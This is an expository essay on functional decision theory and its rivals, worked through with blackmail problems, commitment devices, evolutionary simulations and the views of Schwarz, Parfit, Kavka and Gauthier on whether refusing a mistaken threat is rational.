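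Suppose he has the letter. He therefore works with the output for "letter", and tries out each value it could have.

He first sets the output for "letter" to "pay". The blackmailer predicts payment with probability 1, so she runs the program with probability 1. The letter comes, that output determines his act, and he pays. He loses $1,000 and has no chance of losing $1,000,000.

Then he sets the output for "letter" to "refuse". The blackmailer predicts refusal, so the probability that she runs the program is zero. If she did run it, he would be certain to lose $1,000,000. But no letter comes, so the output for "no letter" determines what he does, and he loses nothing.

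He compares losing $1,000 with losing nothing, and the procedure returns "refuse". The blackmailer can follow the same calculation, so she leaves him alone.

The table sets this beside the calculation under CDT, and adds two cases in which the blackmailer sometimes threatens a refuser by mistake.

| What the agent supposes | Chance that she runs the program | Loss if she does | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
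| CDT, he pays | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| CDT, he refuses | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| FDT, output is "pay" | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| FDT, output is "refuse", no mistakes | 0% | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| FDT, output is "refuse", 0.09% mistakes | 0.09% | $1,000,000 | $900 |
| FDT, output is "refuse", 0.11% mistakes | 0.11% | $1,000,000 | $1,100 |

Both theories assign the same loss to each act once the program is running. They differ only in whether the probability that it is running can vary from row to row.

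If the predictor is perfect, an agent who would refuse gets no letter, so he judges refusal by a situation in which he never refuses anybody. Schwarz thinks FDT therefore can't be explained in terms of what would happen if the agent refused, because he can only refuse if there is a letter. Schwarz recommends that FDT's defenders speak only of what would happen if FDT gave a certain output. In Soares and Fallenstein's picture, the agent acts as if he can't tell whether he is really looking at the deployed virus or is only part of the blackmailer's prediction, since the prediction is about what he would do if he saw it.

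### When the blackmailer makes mistakes

If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, setting the output to "refuse" no longer removes every threat. But the target then loses $900 on average, which is still less than the $1,000 he loses by setting it to "pay", so he refuses.

An agent who has received the letter knows that he is one of the blackmailer's mistakes, and that he is about to lose $1,000,000 he could save by paying $1,000. This doesn't affect the formula's result, because the letter only showed him which output to set, and the $900 and the $1,000 are the same as before it came.

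The FDT agent also has no wish to switch to CDT, even briefly. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that, by his own reckoning, a decision procedure that found a way to pay after receiving a letter would attract more letters. An agent bound by a penalty contract would gladly pay to get out of it at this point, but the FDT agent needs no contract because he still wants to refuse.

He pays at an error rate of 0.11%, so FDT does not always refuse blackmail. It refuses when *e* < *r* / *L* and pays when *e* is higher, the same threshold as in the earlier comparison of payers and refusers.

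FDT also supplies the reasoning that Soares and Fallenstein wanted for Retro Blackmail. An FDT system regards itself and the copy of its original code as performing the same computation, so it refuses. It would also accept a free modification that guaranteed refusal.

### XOR Blackmail

FDT does not just follow correlations, even though refusers rarely receive letters. EDT does follow them, and it gives different advice from FDT in Mechanical Blackmail. Another problem shows the difference from the opposite side.

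Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case called XOR Blackmail, as does *Cheating Death in Damascus*. The name refers to the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two things is true. A homeowner has heard a rumour that his house has termites, which would cost him $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. She writes a letter asking for $1,000, and sends it only if either there are no termites and he will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and he will not pay. The homeowner receives the letter, which explains all this.

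Under EDT, he takes the letter as given and asks which act would be better news. If he pays, there are no termites and he loses $1,000. If he refuses, there are termites and he loses $1,000,000. He therefore pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there are termites.

Suppose that 1% of such houses have termites. A homeowner who would pay gets the letter whenever his house is sound. He loses $1,000 in 99% of cases and $1,000,000 in the other 1%, which averages $10,990. A homeowner who would refuse gets the letter only when he has termites, and loses $10,000 on average. Paying saves nobody's house and costs $990 on average. (*Cheating Death in Damascus* charges the payer $1,000 even when he gets no letter, which adds another $10 but doesn't change the answer.)

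Soares and Fallenstein's original version is harsher. Their stock-trading system assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the researcher asks for $100 million. The system loses an average of $100.2 million if it pays whenever he writes, compared with $0.6 million if it refuses.

Agents who follow CDT or FDT refuse to pay for the termite letter. The CDT agent reasons that paying can't affect the termites, so it only adds $1,000 to whatever he loses. The FDT agent considers what would happen if his output for "letter" were different. The predictor depends on that output but the termites don't, so a different output would change the conditions under which the letter arrives, but not whether the house has termites.

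If both men have termites and you ask what would have happened had they paid, the CDT agent says he would have received the same letter, still had termites, and been $1,000 poorer. His answer implies that the letter would have been false, although its author is honest and never wrong. The FDT agent says he would still have had termites but would not have received the letter.

XOR Blackmail is good evidence against acting on correlations after the letter arrives, but weaker evidence that the agent needs subjunctive dependence. An EDT agent who chose a policy before any letter came would find that payers and refusers have termites equally often, and that payers lose $990 more on average, so he would choose to refuse. He would also refuse in Mechanical Blackmail, where payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose nothing. Much of the benefit in both problems comes from choosing a policy instead of an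 act, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some supporters of FDT hope for an evidential version of it.

### Supposing that a function had a different output

When an FDT agent considers paying, he supposes that his decision function returns "pay" on the input "letter". If the function in fact returns "refuse", he is supposing something mathematically false, like 6288 + 1048 = 3159. One of the two situations he compares in Mechanical Blackmail is therefore impossible. Philosophers call a statement about what would follow from an impossibility a counterpossible, and they have no agreed theory for evaluating one. *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that FDT needs such a theory unless somebody finds another way to specify FDT.

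Schwarz made this one of his main complaints as a referee for a philosophy journal. He has three specific worries.

The first comes from how mathematicians use impossible suppositions. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. They accept anything that follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a contradiction. If the agent reasons like this about "my function returns *pay*", he can conclude that the blackmailer would run the program, and also that she would not. Schwarz's example is Newcomb's problem, where the agent could conclude that the second box would be empty, that it would hold a million, and that it would contain a round square.

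Schwarz's second worry is that the agent's probabilities become incoherent when he supposes that his function returns "pay". The agent must still be certain of elementary arithmetic, or he couldn't calculate anything. But elementary facts of this kind logically entail that the function returns "refuse". He would be certain of the facts but not of what they entail, which the rules of probability forbid. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT meets the conditions of a theorem by James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximization from constraints on an agent's preferences and beliefs. Schwarz doubts this, because the theorem assumes that the agent's probabilities remain coherent when he supposes something.

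The third worry is about how much else changes when the agent supposes that FDT has a different output. Ordinary suppositions concern a particular event, such as a man wiring money on Tuesday, whereas "FDT returns *pay* on this input" has no place or date. If the agent supposes that FDT returns *pay* when a blackmailer demands $1,000, should he also suppose that it returns *pay* when one demands $2,000, or that it recommends settling every lawsuit? Schwarz points out that if other outputs may change as well, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

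Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the general difficulty at some length, though they don't answer these three points one by one, and call it the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They regard it as technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. FDT also requires only an account of how a prediction of the agent would change if his output changed, not a theory of every impossible supposition. People already work this out fairly well when they notice that somebody is predicting them.

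The comparison with mathematicians is only partly helpful. Nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so supposing either answer is an ordinary way to handle ignorance. But an FDT agent may know quite well what she is going to do. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their FDT agent in Newcomb's problem is almost certain that she takes one box, and that she still has to consider taking two. They compare this to considering what properties elliptic curves would have if Fermat's last theorem were false. This comparison is closer to what the agent has to do, but it involves the kind of statement for which a theory is missing.

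They also argue that CDT has a similar problem. In a deterministic world, an agent can take only one act, so anyone who compares two acts imagines at least one that can't happen. Schwarz replies that a man taking one box is an event that could have happened, not a mathematical falsehood, and that in the imagined situation his decision function would be one that takes one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares's formula avoids the problem by requiring the diagram *G* as an input. The diagram shows what changes with the function's output, so the agent can do the calculation without a general theory of the impossible. But while CDT has an established method, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, for working out causal diagrams from observation and experiment, FDT has no counterpart for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

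Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares need an impossible supposition at all. The agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who pays in this situation", which is false of a refuser but possible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a related proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function instead of imagining that his own function behaves differently. They reject it because the predictor predicts his actual function. For the prediction to match the act, he would have to imagine that everyone who predicts his actual function predicts it as if it were the other one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

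Their objection is strong for two agents who reason alike but have no contact, because if one had been a different kind of agent, the other would have stayed the same. It is weaker for most blackmail. If a blackmailer studies a man before she decides whether to threaten him, ordinary causes would have led her to a different prediction if he had been a different kind of man. In that case, Schwarz's simpler supposition gives the same result as FDT, which is to refuse, because refusers get no letter.

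In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett looks for another way to keep the benefits, using a policy-based causal decision theory. This theory retains CDT's view that only causal dependence matters, but applies it so as to give weight to predictions and simulations of the agent. As in FDT, the agent declines to take some of his observations as given, which is the feature many people find hardest to accept.

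The missing theory matters little in Mechanical Blackmail, because the problem stipulates that the prediction matches the agent's output. A real blackmailer knows a man from his letters, from gossip and from what people like him usually do, and only some of that evidence would be different if the man reasoned differently. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that FDT also needs an account of how similar two procedures must be before they vary together. Without one, the agent has to guess how often this blackmailer would threaten him if he were a refuser. He refuses if he guesses 0.05%, because refusing then costs $500 on average, but he pays if he guesses 0.2%, which raises the average cost of refusing to $2,000.

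## Comparing results: commitment devices against functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that agents who follow functional decision theory (FDT) don't need "costly precommitment mechanisms", because they always act as they would have committed themselves to act. A simple way to check this in Mechanical Blackmail is to compare an FDT agent with an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) and can buy a commitment device for $50. Suppose both are certain to meet the blackmailer, and she is equally good at recognizing the device and the FDT agent's reasoning. The table gives their average losses at three rates of mistaken threats.

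| Agent | *e* = 0 | *e* = 0.09% | *e* = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, no device | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| CDT, $50 device | $50 | $950 | $2,050 |
| FDT | $0 | $900 | $1,000 |

At an error rate of 0.09%, the CDT agent with a device loses $50 more than the FDT agent, which is the price of the device. At 0.2%, refusing is a bad policy, so the FDT agent pays the blackmailer, a sensible CDT agent doesn't buy the device, and both lose $1,000. If the device were free, a CDT agent who knew the error rate would do as well as the FDT agent in every column.

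A CDT agent who can buy the device in time never has to do worse than the FDT agent by more than its price. He can also go without it, so he never has to do worse by more than the device is worth to him. If he has only a 5% chance of meeting the blackmailer and *e* is 0.09%, he loses $50 on average without a device and the FDT agent loses $45. The device would be a waste of money, but without it he loses only $5 more on average than the FDT agent.

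FDT has a larger advantage over an agent who commits too late or not at all, and it also has an advantage over one who chooses the wrong commitment. Suppose that half of all blackmailers are careful and wrongly threaten 0.05% of refusers, that the other half are careless and wrongly threaten 0.2%, and that the victim can tell which kind he faces. An FDT agent refuses the careful blackmailers and pays the careless ones, losing $750 on average. Even a free device that blocks every payment raises the average loss to $1,250, which is worse than having no device. A device with an exception for careless blackmailers would match the FDT agent's $750, but its owner would have to think of the exception in advance.

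### The cost of being recognized

These results assume that the blackmailer can recognize an FDT agent without effort. Schwarz specifies that FDT agents face less blackmail if they are *known* to be FDT agents.

If the blackmailer can't tell FDT agents from payers at all, she threatens both equally often, and a victim who follows FDT pays. An FDT agent who knows that nobody recognizes him therefore loses $1,000 like everyone else. If he wrongly thinks the blackmailer can read him well, he refuses and loses $1,000,000.

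The blackmailer also loses $1,000,000 when she threatens a refuser. But the need to make a profit forces her to be accurate enough to protect refusers only when at least half of her potential victims would refuse. Suppose she threatens every payer in a population of 10,000. If 100 people are refusers, the 9,900 payers bring her $9.9 million, so she can threaten nine refusers by mistake and still make a profit. That is an error rate of 9%, 90 times the rate at which refusing stops being worthwhile. If half the population are refusers, the 5,000 payers bring her $5 million, and she makes a profit only if she threatens fewer than five of the 5,000 refusers, an error rate below 0.1%. When refusers are rare, they therefore have to make themselves easy to recognize.

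An FDT agent may therefore want to spend money on evidence, just as an agent with a contract may want to pay a notary. Suppose a blackmailer knows so little about him that *e* is 0.2%. He would pay her $1,000. If he could reduce *e* to 0.05% by spending $300 to show her how he reasons, he would refuse and lose $800 on average, including the $300.

A program could try to prove that it follows FDT by publishing its source code, but it would also have to show that it was running that code. A person has nothing similar to publish, so he would find it easier to prove that he has a commitment device. He could write essays in favour of FDT, but if essays kept blackmailers away, people who would pay would write them too. A notarized contract is better evidence, so a human who follows FDT might sensibly buy a commitment device even though he doesn't need it to make himself refuse. But the blackmailer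 would still wonder whether he will find a way out of a contract, whereas she knows that an FDT agent won't look for one.

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) says FDT offers "costless commitment". If an opponent can predict an agent accurately, the agent's decision process is as visible to the opponent as a public commitment, and the agent gives up nothing to make it visible. Topper adds that FDT does better the more predictive power the opponent has.

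He also argues that people reveal some of their intentions involuntarily. Otherwise, poker would involve only studying the cards. Some biologists and anthropologists think the need to detect and conceal lies was a major cause of the evolution of human intelligence. This suggests that a blackmailer can recognize an honest refuser to some extent, even if he does nothing to prove his intentions. But a blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail needs to be about 99.9% sure that her victim will pay. Few people's faces are that informative, and she can't see his face if she only writes him letters.

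Being known to use FDT can also attract threats. A commenter in the online discussion *Correct. The last time I was negotiating with a self-described FDT agent* proposes to blackmail people because they use FDT, whatever he expects them to do, and says he is happy to accept their refusal. Since refusing wouldn't have prevented the threat, FDT recommends paying. The commenter advises against openly committing to any decision theory. An agent whose commitment device makes payment impossible would lose $1,000,000 to this blackmailer instead of $1,000, but a blackmailer who wants money has no reason to threaten that agent.

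### An evolutionary model

Topper also built a computer simulation in which FDT agents compete with other types. The agents play a game many times, and those who score well are more likely to reproduce. In each generation, 1% of the population reproduce, 1% die, and 0.1% change to a random type. Topper hoped this would settle part of the argument about rationality by showing whether agents become more common if they are willing to give something up after the prediction is made.

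One of the games is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 7 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, agents who always cooperate, and agents who always defect (as CDT recommends). Before playing, each player gets a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time.

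The FDT agents cooperate if the signal indicates another FDT agent, because the other player then probably reasons the same way and will reach the same conclusion. Otherwise they defect. In the first generation they average 6.8 points a game, compared with 6.1 for CDT agents and 3.1 for agents that always cooperate. FDT agents eventually take over. They also take over when CDT agents start with a large majority, but only because mutation keeps adding FDT agents. Without mutation, CDT agents continue to outnumber them by about nine to one.

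The result depends on the signal's accuracy. When the signal is right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents never find cooperation worthwhile, so they defect and score the same as CDT agents. FDT agents start to take over when accuracy reaches about 65%.

Topper's second game is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which resembles blackmail more closely because the predictor bases her decision on how the agent would respond to it. One box always contains $1,000. The other contains $10,000 if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind, and she is right 99% of the time. An FDT agent earns $9,910 on average and a CDT agent earns $1,100. FDT agents quickly take over, even when the population starts with only CDT agents. Topper then ran the game six times with random prizes and with accuracies between 50% and 100%. FDT agents quickly became dominant in three runs, where the lowest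 accuracy was 68.9%.

In a third game, each player tries to guess two thirds of the average guess. FDT agents settle at about 78% of the population and CDT agents at 22%. This result is weaker evidence, because Topper's CDT agents ignore the other CDT agents when they estimate the average. He acknowledges this makes them rather shallow.

Accuracies of 65% to 69% are too low for an FDT agent to gain by refusing in Mechanical Blackmail. In the transparent-box game, the agent gives up a small sum for a good chance of a large one, whereas a victim who refuses in Mechanical Blackmail risks a large sum to save a small one. If the blackmailer is equally good at recognizing payers and refusers, and is right 68.9% of the time, a refuser loses $311,000 on average and a payer loses $689. An FDT agent would therefore pay, and he would do no better than a CDT agent. He would gain by refusing only if she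 was right more than about 99.9% of the time. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, an accuracy of just over 60% would be enough, so Topper's results are encouraging for agents who face large demands but not for those who face small ones.

Agents in the model also lose no points by sending a signal, and they can't fake one. In the first generation of the Prisoner's Dilemma, FDT agents score 0.7 points a game more than CDT agents, so they would have lost their lead if signaling had taken more than 0.7 points a game from them.

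The simulation also has no agents who can use a commitment device. At 90% accuracy, FDT agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate with anyone who appears to be their own type. Agents who had bound themselves to that rule and recognized each other equally well would score the same. The model therefore supports the view that a recognizable disposition helps, but it doesn't show that FDT is a better way to get one than a commitment.

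### Which results to count

In Mechanical Blackmail, FDT agents lose less on average than CDT agents when the error rate is below 0.1%. Schwarz questions whether averages are the right measure. He points out that victims who have already received a threat do much better if they follow CDT. The difference is $999,000 per victim.

In a comment under his post, Schwarz agrees that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He prefers to judge the theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how those problems came about. On this test, it doesn't count in FDT's favour that its followers rarely receive threats. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better by this standard, but admits he can't prove that it is the better test.

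Yudkowsky and Soares defend the average by asking what we would want for people we love. They think everyone can agree that a beloved daughter following FDT would be great news, because she will get more of what she wants from life. They say it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were one whose textbooks we should hide from her.

Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to ask which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent to give it the best results over its lifetime. But he thinks the answer depends on what the agent will encounter and what it cares about, and he doesn't think we can infer from it which choices are rational.

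A commenter called James suggests treating thought experiments like software tests. A decision theory takes a problem as input and returns a strategy, and another program scores the strategy. If one theory gets the top score on every test, he expects it to do well in realistic situations too. Schwarz replies that somebody still has to decide what counts as passing. Refusing gets the top score if the program evaluates strategies from before the blackmailer makes her prediction, but paying gets it if the evaluation starts when the letter arrives.

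The two measures differ most in a case that *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* discusses. An agent has to take one of two transparent boxes. The left one contains a live bomb, and taking the right one costs a small fee. A predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that he would take the right box on seeing it. She would have kept the left box empty if she had predicted that he would take it. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and he knows that nobody will ever predict his actions again. FDT tells him to take the left box, which kills him, because agents who would do this almost always find the box empty and save the fee, so they do slightly better on average.

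None of this gives commitment devices an advantage over FDT. Counting only people who have received a letter favours those who pay over those who refuse, whether they refuse because of a commitment device or because they follow FDT.

### Cases where FDT does worse

Schwarz also describes a case called Procreation, in which he thinks FDT agents do worse even on average. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, his father would probably not have had him, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT agent with the same father has no children and is happier.

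Suppose a happy life is worth 100, a miserable one 10 and never existing 0, and suppose the father was certain to do what FDT recommends. The FDT son gets 10 and the CDT son gets 100. But the CDT son exists only because his father followed FDT. If his father had followed CDT, the son would never have existed and would have got 0. FDT sons do worse than CDT sons if both have FDT fathers, but better if every son follows the same theory as his father.

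One commenter argues that the comparison is unfair because CDT and FDT agents face different payoffs. The CDT agent can choose a happy life, whereas the FDT agent's alternative to a miserable life is not existing. Other commenters doubt that the father could have faced the same choice, because his own existence would then have to depend on what his father did, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz replies that he said only that the son has reason to believe his father faced the same choice, and that this is enough for FDT to give its advice.

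Procreation differs from blackmail because the father never studied his son, whereas a blackmailer studies her victim and would have made a different prediction if he had been a different kind of person. An engineer designing only the son couldn't change what the father did, so to give the son the best life, she would build him to have no children. FDT gives different advice because it also counts the choices of other people who follow FDT. Even someone who judges theories by lifetime results could therefore prefer an agent who refuses blackmail but doesn't follow FDT in Procreation.

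In a later post, Schwarz gives a simpler case called Newcomb's Revenge. An agent can take a closed box, either alone or together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A demon has tried to predict what he would do in the original Newcomb's problem. If she thinks he would take only one box there, she leaves the closed box empty. If she thinks he would take both, she puts $1,000,000 in it.

Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, including FDT agents. But if the demon is right about them, FDT agents get $1,000 and CDT agents get $1,001,000. A CDT agent who had committed to taking one box in the original problem would also get only $1,000. Newcomb's Revenge is therefore as much a problem for commitment devices as it is for FDT.

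If the predictions are perfect, an agent who takes one box gets $999,000 more than one who takes both in the original problem, and $1,000,000 less in Newcomb's Revenge. He does better overall only if he is at least slightly more likely to face the original problem. Schwarz sees no reason to think that either is more likely. One commenter disagrees, because people often decide whether to trust someone by judging his character, which resembles the original problem, and hardly anyone rewards people for being untrustworthy. Schwarz replies that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other, so the everyday cases may not be Newcomb problems.

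### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares had already acknowledged that cases like Newcomb's Revenge are possible. They mention a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. No theory can do best everywhere, because someone can always punish the people who follow it. They therefore claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as its rivals in what they call fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how he behaves in that problem.

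On this definition, Newcomb's Revenge is unfair because the demon rewards behaviour in a different problem. Punishing someone just for following FDT is also unfair. Newcomb's problem and Mechanical Blackmail are fair because the predictor responds only to what the agent will do in the problem itself, whatever the agent's reasoning.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness formally. For example, suppose somebody has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the agent's action, so the problem seems to count as fair, but the FDT agent always loses, while a CDT agent might win. They think it would be fairer to compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of itself, but they don't know how to make such adjustments in general.

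Schwarz objects that this definition of fairness favours FDT. A CDT agent can call Newcomb's problem unfair because the result depends partly on what is already in the closed box, which he can't control. He can say the same of Mechanical Blackmail, where the program is already running. Someone who follows evidential decision theory could interpret "depends" differently, and her theory would then often do better than FDT. Schwarz concludes that no neutral definition of fairness makes FDT the winner in every fair problem.

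People sympathetic to FDT also disagree about whether it makes the wrong decision in any known problem. In the online discussion *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?*, one participant says that it does not. Another answers with a list of open problems for updateless decision theory (UDT) that Vladimir Slepnev compiled 13 years earlier, and says that FDT and UDT both seem to choose wrongly in two of them.

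The calculation for Mechanical Blackmail requires only an estimate of how often blackmailers threaten people who would pay and people who would refuse, not a general definition of fairness. A blackmailer who wants money cares whether her victim will pay, but has no reason to care which decision theory he follows. She gains nothing by seeking out people who would refuse. To put a victim in a position like Newcomb's Revenge, she would have to punish people for being the kind who refuse blackmail, at a loss to herself.

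## Is it rational to refuse once the threat has arrived?

Suppose the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers, and one of these refusers has just received her letter. He has no contract, no trustee and no reputation to protect. Before the letter came, being a refuser saved him $100 on average. Refusing now will cost him $999,000 more than paying. People who agree on both figures still disagree about whether he should refuse.

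### The argument from precommitment

Yudkowsky and Soares think he should refuse. One of their arguments starts from what he would have wanted to commit himself to. They give it for Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, but it carries over to blackmail:

1. Before any threat, it is rational to commit yourself to refusing.
2. If it is rational to commit yourself to an act, it is rational to behave predictably as though you had done so.
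3. Therefore it is rational to refuse, even if you never made the commitment.

Few people dispute premise 1, as long as the commitment is cheap and the blackmailer seldom makes mistakes, but premise 2 is disputed. The argument for premise 2 is that the blackmailer doesn't care why a victim would refuse. If his own reasoning makes him refuse as reliably as a contract would, and she can see this, she leaves him alone and he doesn't have to pay for a contract.

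One argument against refusing is that a commitment does its good before the blackmailer makes her prediction, while the refusal comes afterwards. A man who has locked his money away can't pay, but a man who has received the letter and still has $1,000 in the bank must decide whether to, and refusing can no longer stop her from threatening him. It also doesn't help to say that he refuses predictably. If she had predicted his refusal, she wouldn't have sent the letter, so he only ever has to refuse when she has failed to predict it.

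Yudkowsky and Soares use a case called Parfit's Hitchhiker to try to weaken resistance to this kind of reasoning. A man is stranded in the desert and will die without help, which for him would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. A driver offers to take him to the city if he will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make him pay once they arrive, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. If he follows causal decision theory (CDT), he won't pay once he is safe, because he will have nothing to gain by it. He knows this in the desert, so he can't honestly promise to pay, and she almost certainly drives off without him.

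Many people think the hitchhiker should pay once he reaches the city. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that his choice has the same structure as the transparent-box problem, where most people think it rational to take the extra $1,000. They suspect that people judge the hitchhiker's case differently because they vividly imagine dying in the desert or think it wrong to cheat a rescuer. They conclude that intuitions that depend so much on how a problem is described deserve little trust.

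So Yudkowsky and Soares need another reason to accept premise 2, and they appeal to results. They also argue that a rational agent should never expect new information to make him worse off, whereas a follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in the transparent box. But they say both arguments get their force from the better results of agents who follow functional decision theory (FDT). If people needed to bind or blindfold themselves to do well, Yudkowsky and Soares would plausibly endorse doing so instead. Premise 2 therefore depends on counting the threats that nobody made as part of a refuser's results, which critics of FDT reject as a test of what to do now.

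Defenders of CDT traditionally argue for paying by appealing to dominance. One act dominates another if, with the rest of the world held fixed, it is sometimes better and never worse. If the blackmailer's program is running, being willing to pay saves the agent $999,000, and if it isn't running, it costs him nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this comparison changes his response while keeping her prediction the same, which they think an agent shouldn't do. Each theory has its own version of dominance, depending on what it holds fixed, so they don't think dominance can decide between the theories.

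### Good reasons for becoming irrational

An older tradition accepts premise 1 and denies premise 2. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a robber who threatens a man's children to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him completely irrational for a while, so he no longer responds to threats and the robber can't use them to get anything out of him. On this view, it was rational for the man to take the drug even though what he does under its influence is irrational.

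Parfit has another example that is closer to blackmail. Two people share an island, and one forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow them both up. The threatener always carries out his threats. The victim manages to turn himself into someone who ignores threats, and even comes to believe that ignoring them is rational. The threatener can see the change and stops threatening him. One day the threatener forgets, and threatens to blow up the island unless the victim hands over a coconut. The victim refuses and both die.

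The threat over the coconut is a mistaken threat. Parfit thinks the victim had good reason to change himself and acquire his new belief, but that the belief is false and the refusal irrational. A belief can be worth having for its effects without being true. If somebody offered you $1,000,000 to believe that the moon is hollow, you would have a reason to try, but the offer would not be evidence that the moon is hollow.

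In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka also argued that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. The paper concerns cases in which someone can prevent a grave harm only by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliating would do great harm and no good.

Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes a case that doesn't involve morality. A billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting damage. You would receive the money before the time comes to drink, and you could keep it without drinking. You may not make a bet or hire someone to force you. Kavka thought that a rational person would have great difficulty winning the money. At midnight you know that you will have no reason to drink the toxin, and you can't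 intend to do something you know you will have no reason to do.

Kavka rules out commitment devices, so his puzzle tests whether someone can get the benefit of a commitment just by resolving to act. If Kavka is right, a victim who believes that paying will be rational once the letter comes can't simply intend to refuse, and a good predictor will see that he doesn't. His beliefs about rationality therefore affect how he fares. If he accepts premise 2, he expects to have a reason to refuse and can form the intention without help, but if he rejects it, he needs a contract, a robot or strong pride to make him refuse.

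Causal decision theorists such as Burgess and Joyce accept that their theory advises people to bind themselves against its own later advice. The best defence of this position is that the two pieces of advice don't contradict each other, because the agent has different options at the two times. Before the prediction, he can choose whether to be someone the blackmailer will threaten, but once he has the letter, he can choose only how much to lose.

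Yudkowsky and Soares think a correct theory should recommend its own use, and they give CDT credit only for revealing its own flaws. Parfit, by contrast, held that a theory about what we have reason to do could be correct even if it implied that we should stop believing it. The disagreement is partly about what a theory of rationality is for. If agents who have a theory want to replace it, that is a serious fault in a method meant to be built into agents, but it may be no fault in a standard for judging acts.

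### Gauthier's change of mind

David Gauthier defended both sides of this argument at different times. In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), he argued that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliation because it will probably deter an attack, it is also rational to retaliate when deterrence fails. Adopting the policy means accepting a small risk of having to carry it out, and on this view a person can't accept the policy as rational but reject the act it requires.

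Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier gave up this claim about threats. Carrying out a plan passes his new test if the person will do better than if he had never adopted it. Keeping a promise can pass. The hitchhiker who pays the driver is $1,000 poorer, but without his promise he would be dead. Carrying out a failed threat doesn't pass, because the threat has gained its maker nothing and carrying it out makes him worse off.

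A vow to refuse blackmail is like a threat, because the victim warns the blackmailer that he will harm them both if she goes ahead. Suppose she sends the letter by mistake. He should refuse under Gauthier's earlier principle, because adopting the policy reduced his average loss from $1,000 to $900. But he should pay under the later test, because refusing would cost him $1,000,000, and he would have lost only $1,000 if he had never adopted the policy.

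| | Hitchhiker who has reached the city | Refuser who has received a letter by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Keeps the $1,000 | Pays the blackmailer |
| Gauthier's earlier principle | Pays the driver | Refuses |
| Gauthier's later test | Pays the driver | Pays the blackmailer |
| FDT | Pays the driver | Refuses |

Judging the choice only after the threat has arrived saves the target from the worst result, but it also removes his protection against being threatened. Every threat that reaches a refuser is a mistake, so a target who makes an exception for mistakes pays every time, and a blackmailer who understands this will expect him to pay.

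Gauthier's later test also weakens the argument from the hitchhiker. Yudkowsky and Soares list *Assure and Threaten* among the works with ideas reminiscent of FDT, and it agrees with them that the hitchhiker should pay. But someone who is sure that the hitchhiker should pay can accept Gauthier's test and still give in to blackmail. The test separates the two cases because the hitchhiker has already benefited from his plan when the time comes to pay, while someone who planned to refuse blackmail has gained nothing from that plan if the threat arrives anyway.

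### One dollar against ruin

In Schwarz's example, refusing would do you far more harm than paying. You have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Schwarz stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so even someone who follows FDT might receive the threat. You are also rationally certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't discourage anyone else from blackmailing you.

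Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay once the threat has arrived. A supporter of FDT says that someone who refuses would probably not have received the threat. Schwarz asks how that is relevant, since avoiding the blackmail is no longer an option.

If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and the blackmailer threatens one refuser in two million by mistake, a refuser loses 50 cents on average and a payer loses $1. An FDT agent who is threatened accepts ruin because a policy of refusing loses 50 cents less on average than a policy of paying.

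The commenter James objects that Schwarz is relying on a feeling that small demands are different from large ones, and that FDT already allows for this, since an FDT agent pays the $1 if the blackmailer is fallible enough. Schwarz agrees, but replies that the agent still refuses for some very small error rate, and that one such case is enough for his objection to FDT.

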